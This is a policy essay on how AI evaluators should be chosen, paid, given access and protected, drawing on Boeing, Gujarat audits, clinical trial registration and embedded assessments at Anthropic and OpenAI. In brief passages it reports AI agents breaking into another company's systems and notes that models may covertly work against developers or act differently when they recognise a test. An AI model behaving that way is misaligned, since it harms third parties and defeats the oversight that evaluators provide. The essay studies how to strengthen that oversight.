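Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) lists among the main problems the conflict of interest of the representatives, Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives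 who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The report also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

The arrangement was not the only cause. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own engineers did not fully understand MCAS (*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, 2021). An assessor on a public salary might have missed the danger for the same reason. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging on other safety questions, so a public agency can also yield to pressure from a developer.

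Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals whom manufacturers pick for this work. Manufacturers still pay them. This is a reasonable compromise if the FAA cannot hire enough engineers, but the Gujarat results suggest that payment needs to change too.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Paying assessors from a pooled fund and having a third party assign them removes their strongest incentive to please the developer, because no developer can reward or punish a particular assessor. Developers can still bear the cost, as Gujarat's plants do.

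The extra cost in Gujarat was modest. Duflo and colleagues put it at around $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, against benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. A greater difficulty is that somebody must run the fund, decide who qualifies and make developers take part. In Gujarat, a regulator with the power to shut plants down did this. Whoever holds that position also becomes a target for influence. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a period longer than the two-year study.

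Random assignment also needs plenty of competent assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can assess advanced AI. If only three can properly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and two of them have advised its developer, only one independent assessor is left. A third party could instead match assessors to systems by expertise and choose at random only when several are equally suitable. This gives less protection than full random assignment because the third party has discretion, but it avoids sending a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biology test.

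Back-checks may transfer more easily. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model. This works well for tests that produce a number, but less well for judgements, such as whether the safety requirements suit the planned use, because two honest experts may disagree. In one alternative, from a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, the person paying changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it.

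The hospital could apply that idea at little cost by slipping 50 X-rays with answers known from CT scans into the images that the visiting radiologist labels for the assessment. If the radiologist misses many of the collapsed lungs in those X-rays, the hospital learns that the labels are poor before it relies on them. The medical director should sign the team's contract and fix the fee in advance, payable whatever the verdict. If the vendor contributes to the cost, its money should go into a fund that the medical director controls, preferably one shared with other hospitals.

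### Cheaper rules and their limits

Most industries leave the choice with the client and restrict the relationship instead.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is the least controversial of these rules. It costs almost nothing, and the Illinois AI law already includes one. A sensible version would still allow the Gujarat bonus, which rewarded agreement with an independent measurement, so an auditor could earn it by reporting bad news. In a related reform, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general in 2008 to take payment upfront. But an assessor paid a flat or upfront fee could still lose next year's contract over an unfavourable result, and future contracts are the source of the £360,000 in the earlier example.

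Rotating assessors limits how familiar they become with the developer. The factory study suggests changing the individuals who visit, since its finding concerned auditors who returned in person. For company accounts, American law requires the lead audit partner to change every five years but lets the firm stay. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued for rotating the firms too, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Rotation also loses knowledge, and a new assessor may spend months learning how a complicated system works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an assigned auditor for longer than a year where the client's business is hard to learn. Their study also shows that rotation does little by itself. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but the plant chose the replacement.

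Cooling-off periods are meant to stop assessors from favoring a developer they hope to work for. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. As the last section explained, these periods also keep scarce experts out of AI assessment. A short ban on moving from an assessor to a developer it has just assessed still seems worthwhile, but a long ban on movement in both directions probably isn't while the field is so small.

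Disclosure is popular because it requires so little of anyone, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, and the volunteers did not discount it enough to offset the bias. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Disclosure is more useful to a reader who can choose a different assessor, as the hospital could if the visiting radiologist disclosed paid work for the vendor.

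### Accreditation and AEF-1

Accreditation means that an outside body checks an assessor's competence and procedures. It can keep out firms that cannot do the work, and the threat of losing it gives the others a reason to be careful. But certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, even though they could lose it. The certificates covered the team's qualifications, and nobody regularly checked whether the readings were accurate. An accreditation body for AI assessors should therefore repeat some of their tests as well as read their manuals.

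It would also need to decide what counts as competence. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Some candidates are technical evaluators who know how models behave and how people attack them, while others are assurance firms that know how to examine a company's controls and records. Strict rules based on one group's skills would exclude the other. They could also exclude small non-profits, which do some of the most capable testing but may not be able to afford the paperwork.

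The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has produced a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If one evaluator refuses an unsuitable contract, the developer can hire another, but that is harder if all the competent ones insist on the same terms. A developer can still go to a firm outside the group, however. Evaluators also stand to gain from a standard that requires more of developers and makes it harder for new evaluators to enter the field, so regulators should ask people other than evaluators what is missing from a standard before adopting it.

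### The White House accord

The largest test of these ideas so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An internal team should check that the monitoring and other controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

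The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines that followed on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who signs in December may not know what the company will count as a working control, and the company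 can still write standards it knows it will meet.

Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before 2009. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the rules demanded it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another auditor's point of view, acknowledges the same interest and argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Their commercial motive doesn't make them wrong, and the price of 10,000 rupees for a pollution report in Gujarat was an example of such undercutting.

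The accord's defenders have interests too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasised the several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The auditors will examine Meta, and a voluntary scheme may spare it a stricter law. A better argument for the accord is speed. The companies should have auditors in place about three months after signing, whereas the Illinois audit requirement does not start until 2028. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open making its measures law.

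Speed has some value if the first contracts do not establish bad habits. The internal teams will be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, so the external auditor matters more than being one of four layers suggests. A pooled fund would take more than a few weeks to build, and six companies could not credibly run one for their own auditors. Each company could instead have its independent board committee choose the auditor, rather than the executives who want to release the model. It could also exclude any firm that helped design the controls, agree a fixed fee for two or three years, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random share of the tests. Each contract should also bar the company from dismissing the auditor or cutting the fee because of an unwelcome finding.

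## Agreeing access, publication and escalation

An assessor whom the developer cannot choose, pay or dismiss may still learn very little, because the developer usually decides what the assessor sees. The developer also usually decides how much of the report to make public. The contract settles both, often before anyone has examined the system. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on someone else for computing power or access to the models had at most partial independence. The researchers conclude that access has to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. Twelve projects are a small sample, but the terms that leading AI companies have agreed with their assessors show the same pattern.

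### What each depth of access can show

An assessor who sees only published documents can check whether the developer's argument is coherent, but cannot find out what the developer left out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been true, but readers could not have learned from it how close the estimate was to two.

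An assessor who can query the finished system learns how it behaves on the inputs tried. A hospital can learn a great deal about the X-ray software this way, because it can run hundreds of its own images and compare the answers with CT scans. An assessor learns much less about a general-purpose AI model. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but many harmless answers may only mean that the assessor asked the wrong questions or that a filter blocked the dangerous answers.

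In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, raises three other objections to testing only the finished model: companies use models internally long before releasing them, much of the danger depends on the controls around a model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to offer embedded assessments when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the point about internal use is hard to dispute, since testing just before release cannot prevent an accident months earlier.

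Internal records and conversations with staff show how the developer reached its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the X-ray example, the labelling instructions would show that the vendor's radiologists had worked from X-rays alone, which explains the flattering miss rate of 3.3%. But records can be out of date, and staff may hold back if they expect a manager to hear what they said.

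To learn whether safeguards work as the documents describe, an assessor needs access to live internal systems. At the hospital, this would mean watching the software run in the image archive for a week. The team might discover that X-rays from the portable machine, which serves the sickest patients, never reach the software. Even with this access, the assessor can draw conclusions only about the parts they examined, as they were at the time.

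### Two scales for access and assurance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to clarify what it means.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
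|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send queries and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

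Internal values, such as the X-ray software's confidence score, help an assessor distinguish failures that look the same when only the presence or absence of a flag is visible. Suppose the software flags every image that scores above 50, and it misses a collapsed lung. If the image scored 48, the threshold may be slightly too high. If it scored 3, the software probably cannot recognise that kind of collapse, and moving the threshold will not help.

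The same paper treats time as part of access. Evaluators of AI models have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

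AAL-1 was best practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the few leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

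Until then, even a thorough assessment partly depends on the developer's honesty, so an assessor should state the level of access or assurance near the top of the report, beside the verdict. Otherwise a reader may give "we found no serious problem" the same weight after four days of queries as after four months inside the company.

### Why developers hold back

AI companies tend to present outside testing as an addition to their own. OpenAI, for example, says independent evaluations supplement those it conducts under its own safety framework. This is reasonable, because an outside assessor with three weeks cannot repeat everything a permanent team has done, but it leaves the company to decide when it needs a supplement. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote the safety policies of three developers, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation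 "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

Developers also worry that access will expose secrets or allow misuse. An outsider who sees a model's internal probabilities may work out its size and design, and one given a version without safeguards could misuse it. Assessors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Assessors working on site also overhear things, and employees may tell them more in conversation than in writing.

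The legal worry is that a written finding can end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny could therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a competitor avoids by refusing.

Other industries handle these problems and still allow inspection. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a law office, which logs each visit and lets nobody take copies away. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank under inspection and can read its systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet.

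These precautions reduce the assessor's independence. If the assessor must use the developer's laptop and store notes on its servers, the developer could learn which problems the assessor is pursuing before the assessor is ready to discuss them. A contract can let the developer log access for security but bar the managers under assessment from reading the logs or notes.

### The first embedded assessments

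In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work inside a developer with access like an employee's. METR carried out the first two in 2026, on terms that still left much to the developer's goodwill.

During the METR employee's three weeks at Anthropic in March, the company gave him substantial access and made staff available throughout, according to METR (2026). He found weaknesses in the part of its safeguards he examined, but concluded that none seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had declined to fix the weaknesses.

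The investigation at OpenAI began under tighter limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research agreed to answer seven questions about the AI agents that had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI set the range of dates and asked for one of the questions. The agreement excluded the matters on which the public arguably most needed an outside opinion: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

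The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had blocked all access to the model after the incident, including for its own researchers. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not retrieve it directly from its systems.

The investigators got more access by asking than the original contract would suggest. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. During the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI used a broader search and supplied 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators substantially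 revised their report as a result. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have based their conclusions on a much smaller sample that the company had selected.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood published 91 pages on 26 August and OpenAI published its own 37 pages the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's version beforehand.

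METR took no payment for this work, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for analysis. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR admits that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A developer that can refuse future assessments has some influence over an assessor even without paying it, and only an obligation to admit assessors would remove that influence.

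### What the autumn agreements changed

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with such access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto publication of the six evaluators' conclusions. It could still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

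METR's next report tested that distinction. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

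Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to ask why. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the company broadly agreed with the findings, so nothing suggests that it was hiding bad news. But a right to publish conclusions is much less useful without the evidence. Parliament has to trust METR, the only outsider known to have seen the figures. A contract could allow the same public redactions but name in advance a regulator or second assessor who may read the full version in confidence.

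OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

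Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a planned test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one person's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over the kind of evidence that made on-site work attractive.

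Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of OpenAI's promise, because each assessor receives only what OpenAI considers necessary for a particular evaluation. He is right that they fall short, but a narrow agreement with published limits may be more informative than a broad promise of access that outsiders cannot check.

| Assessment | People and time | Main limit on the work | What the developer could redact |
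|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, with Redwood, July to August | Three people, six days | No queries to the main model; safeguards out of scope | Anything non-public beyond the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Readers cannot check much of the evidence | Sensitive information, including most of the key evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Employees' statements need confirmation | Confidential information, but not a finding for being unfavourable |

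### Clauses that protect the assessor

Nobody can list in advance everything an assessor will need, so the contract should make it easy to request more access. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessor. A deadline for answering would also help, because a three-day wait for a file can hinder an assessor who has six days on site almost as much as a refusal.

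The assessor should have the final say over the report's wording. Developers should have a short period to correct factual errors, and they can publish a reply if they still disagree. Some contracts might include an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw and block publication of the findings. This clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it leaves readers with a misleading selection of results. If a company commissions four assessments and withdraws from the one that goes badly, the public sees only the three good reports. Requiring the company to disclose the purpose and dates of all four would at least reveal that one is missing.

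A narrow redaction clause lists what the developer may remove. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed four categories: information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The commercial category is the hardest to keep narrow, since almost anything about an AI company's research could help a competitor. The contract could require the developer to explain what harm each commercial redaction prevents. It should also let the assessor tell readers whether the redacted material matters to the conclusions, as METR did in its OpenAI report.

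Assessors need legal protection because testing a system for weaknesses can look like attacking it. Under a safe harbour clause, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The scope needs careful wording, since an assessor who is unsure whether a test is covered will probably skip it. The contract should also preserve the right to report wrongdoing to the authorities and set out what happens if a court demands the assessor's notes. Normally the assessor would warn the developer, where the law allows, so that the developer can ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

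The last protection is a way to take problems to someone with the power to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for responding to the findings. If a serious problem remains unresolved, the assessor should be able to take it to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. They don't specify what should trigger each step, but a time limit is one practical option. For example, any problem that the assessor rates as serious could go to the board automatically if it is still unresolved after 30 days. The assessor then wouldn't have to accuse anyone of failing to act, which is awkward for an outsider working on the developer's premises.

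While assessments remain voluntary, developers can decline to host them, so they may resist giving assessors a way to escalate concerns to government. An assessor without one can still publish, but publication may be slow and, as METR's November report shows, incomplete.

### Advice, veto and required approval

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if decision-makers don't give the findings much weight. That weight depends on the assessor's formal power, which usually takes one of three forms. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. An assessor with a veto can stop the project by objecting. Where the rules require a positive opinion, the project cannot go ahead until the assessor approves it.

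An assessor who says no can stop the project under either a veto or a required positive opinion. If the assessor has not reached a verdict, the project can proceed under a veto but must wait under a required positive opinion.

| Assessor's power | If the assessor says no | If the assessor has not finished |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The project may go ahead | The project may go ahead |
| Veto | The project stops | The project may go ahead |
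| Required positive opinion | The project stops | The project waits |

If the assessor can only advise or veto, a developer that is slow to hand over records can reach its launch date before the assessor has enough evidence to object. If the launch requires the assessor's positive opinion, the same delay holds up the launch, so the developer has a reason to provide access quickly even without a clause requiring it.

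In British defence, the safety assessor gives advice, which the project leader may overrule. European medical device law requires a positive opinion for most diagnostic software, which a company cannot sell without a notified body's certificate. American meat plants are under a continuous version of the same rule and may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are advisory and have influence mainly through publication, so a redaction reduces the assessor's power as well as the reader's understanding.

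Giving an assessor the power to block a launch has drawbacks. It puts more pressure on the assessor and gives a developer that can choose its assessor more reason to look for a lenient one. Managers may also stop thinking hard about safety if they regard it as the assessor's decision. Because so few organisations can assess advanced AI, requiring approval could also delay harmless releases for months. Requiring it makes most sense where a mistake would be severe or irreversible and where someone other than the developer appoints the assessor. For lesser dangers, advice can work well if overruling it is visible and somewhat uncomfortable.

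### What the hospital should demand

The hospital has the most influence over the vendor before it buys the software, so it should put these terms in the purchase contract or a separate agreement for the trial. The medical director can also put the publication and escalation terms in the assessment team's contract.

- **Access to the product.** The team may run the software on the hospital's own X-rays without the vendor present, and sees the confidence score for every image, including those that the software did not flag.
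- **Access to records and staff.** The vendor supplies its results for each test image, its labelling instructions, a list of the images it excluded with reasons, and its record of known failures. The team may also interview the engineers who made those choices.
- **Further requests.** The vendor answers within ten working days and gives a written reason for any refusal. The team treats a claim that it could not check as unproven.
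- **Publication.** The team controls its report and may share it with other hospitals. The vendor has ten working days to correct factual errors. It may remove security details and specified trade secrets, but no test results, and the team may describe what is missing and whether it matters. Patients' identities stay out of every version.
- **Legal protection.** The vendor will not sue over testing or reporting within the agreed scope, and no confidentiality clause prevents the team from reporting a danger to patients.
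- **Escalation.** The team tells the medical director and the vendor about any serious danger within one working day. If it remains unresolved after 30 days, the matter goes to the hospital's board, and the team may also inform the medical devices regulator. If patients are already at risk, the team need not wait.
- **Power over the decision.** The hospital will not start using the software until the team has delivered its opinion, so the vendor gains nothing by delaying. The executive may overrule a negative opinion, but only by giving written reasons to the board. If the hospital wants the software to clear X-rays that no radiologist will read, the executive loses that option and the assessor's opinion must be positive.

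## Writing down the criteria and expected results before testing

Once the vendor has agreed to these terms, the hospital's team should write down the correct answer for each X-ray and what the software must achieve overall before running any X-rays through it. Testers tend to find an output plausible if they see it before settling on the correct answer. If the overall criteria are also left until the results are in, an analyst can choose the measure, patient group or cut-off that lets the software pass.

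### Expected results in software testing

In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers made it a rule that every test case must define its expected output. His reason was that people who want a program to work will often accept a wrong result that looks reasonable, which he put down to "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

Suppose a program is supposed to calculate a drug dose at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. A tester enters a weight of 80 kg and the program returns 1,200 mg. Fifteen times 80 is 1,200, so a tester who starts from the output may check the multiplication and move on. A tester who had worked out the expected result from the specification beforehand would have written down 1,000 mg, and would notice that the program had not applied the maximum.

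The expected result has to come from the requirements. Some teams instead run the program and save its output as the expected result. This can reveal when a later version behaves differently, but it cannot show that the first version was right.

Aviation turned Myers's advice into a formal practice. DO-178C, the standard regulators accept for airliner software, defines a test case as a set of inputs, conditions and expected results. Engineers derive the tests from written requirements and must explain every difference between the expected and actual results. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must check the tests and the explanations.

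In the X-ray example, the visiting radiologist should record each diagnosis before seeing the software's output. Otherwise, the radiologist may believe there is a faint line on the image because the software has drawn a coloured box there.

### When no single output is right

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation tests whether a model did the right thing when given a specific input. In one of its examples, a person asks for the right dose of a drug. A chatbot could word a good answer in many ways, so a tester can't write down one correct output but can still decide in advance what will count as a good answer.

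One option is to ask a panel of experts. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) used the Delphi method to rank pieces of code by how easy they are to understand, which no instrument can measure. In this method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. After three rounds, the senior software engineers' ranking was stable enough to serve as the reference. Anonymity makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share, such as the 100 collapsed lungs that the vendor's radiologists labelled healthy. The hospital should therefore use a panel only for patients without CT scans.

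The team could also set bounds, such as requiring that making an X-ray slightly brighter changes the software's confidence score by no more than five points. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It doesn't require a known diagnosis because it compares two outputs with each other. For the same reason, it can expose inconsistent software but can't detect errors the software makes consistently.

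Testers often score written answers with a rubric, a guide that states what an answer must contain to earn each score. For a question about a child's medicine, a chatbot might earn full marks only if it asks for the child's weight, gives a dose in the correct range and warns about other products containing the same drug. An answer that recommends an overdose would score zero, however good the rest was.

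Experts often find it hard to explain what they look for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews that addressed this problem before anyone built the tests. The interviewers showed experts real AI outputs and asked what had shaped their judgements, instead of asking only for general principles. They then compared several experts' reasoning so that the criteria would not reflect only one person's taste.

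Another AI model often applies the rubric because there are too many answers for people to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to compare these automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score. For instance, a program can easily check whether an answer includes a warning, but not whether a frightened parent would understand it.

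### How the results can shape the criteria

Correct labels do not stop people from adjusting the pass mark. Suppose the hospital tests the software on 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs and wants it to miss at most 5%. It misses 16, or 8%. Someone points out that 10 of the images were blurred, and someone else says that 20 of the collapses were too small to need treatment.

| What the analyst leaves out | Collapsed lungs counted | Missed | Miss rate |
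|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 16 | 8.0% |
| 10 blurred images, of which the software missed 5 | 190 | 11 | 5.8% |
| Also 20 very small collapses, of which it missed 4 | 170 | 7 | 4.1% |

A doctor could defend either exclusion, and both might have been sensible if chosen before the test. But if the software had missed only 4% at first, probably nobody would have looked for blurred images. People tend to examine a disappointing result more closely than a welcome one, and they stop looking once the result improves.

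Tests of general-purpose AI offer even more room for this, because the tester also chooses the prompt's wording, the model's settings and the number of attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask whether researchers shared these specifications in advance and how many configurations they tested. If a team tries 20 prompts and reports only the one that produced the fewest dangerous answers, readers will think the model is safer than it is. The temptation is also greater in AI, because trying another prompt may take a minute, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years.

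### What changed when medicine registered its trials

Pre-registration means recording a study's questions, criteria and analysis, with a date that others can check, before seeing the results. Medical researchers adopted it partly because a trial usually measures many outcomes. With the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to affect each outcome. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to affect at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming one main outcome in advance keeps the chance of a false finding on that outcome at 5%.

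The best-known figures come from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's 2015 paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, which examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared trials from before and after 2000, when the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered in advance.

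| Trials published | Number | Reported a significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000, without registration | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| From 2000, with registration | 25 | 2 (8%) |

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't prove that registration caused it. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, so new treatments had less room to do better, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry funding and the use of placebos, and neither accounted for the change. They could not compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, because every later trial was registered.

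In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without registration, some of those teams could have claimed that this had been their main outcome from the start, which makes registration a more convincing part of the explanation.

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the published report. The COMPare project, led by the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre, made that comparison for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over several weeks in 2015 and 2016. Its results appeared in 2019 as *COMPare: a prospective cohort study correcting and monitoring 58 misreported trials in real time*. On average, each published report correctly gave 76% of the trial's planned main outcomes and included about five new outcomes that were not declared as new. The team sent correction letters about discrepancies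 in 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Some editors and researchers disputed the project's judgements. A mismatch also does not show that anyone meant to mislead, since a team may change an outcome for a good reason and forget to mention it. Still, these journals had all endorsed rules against undeclared changes, and most of the trials broke them. Whoever commissions an AI assessment should therefore name someone to compare the final report with the plan, line by line.

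### Pre-registration for AI evaluations

AI companies publish many test results but seldom explain how they chose the tests. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, looked at recent reports from some of the largest developers and found very little about why they had selected particular benchmarks or whether they had run others. Their proposed remedy is a protocol in six phases:

1. **Goals.** Evaluators state the purpose of the project and what success would look like. They then turn this into something measurable and list their resources, constraints and risks.
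2. **Design.** They survey the available methods, choose one, justify the choice and specify how they will analyse the data.
3. **Plan.** They write a timetable, circulate the plan for comments and submit the final version to a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** They check the data and run a small pilot, documenting anything they change as a result. Then they run the full test.
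5. **Analysis.** They look for unexpected patterns, carry out the planned analysis and work out how uncertain the results are.
6. **Conclusions.** They write up the findings and lessons, then file the report beside the original plan with an explanation of every deviation.

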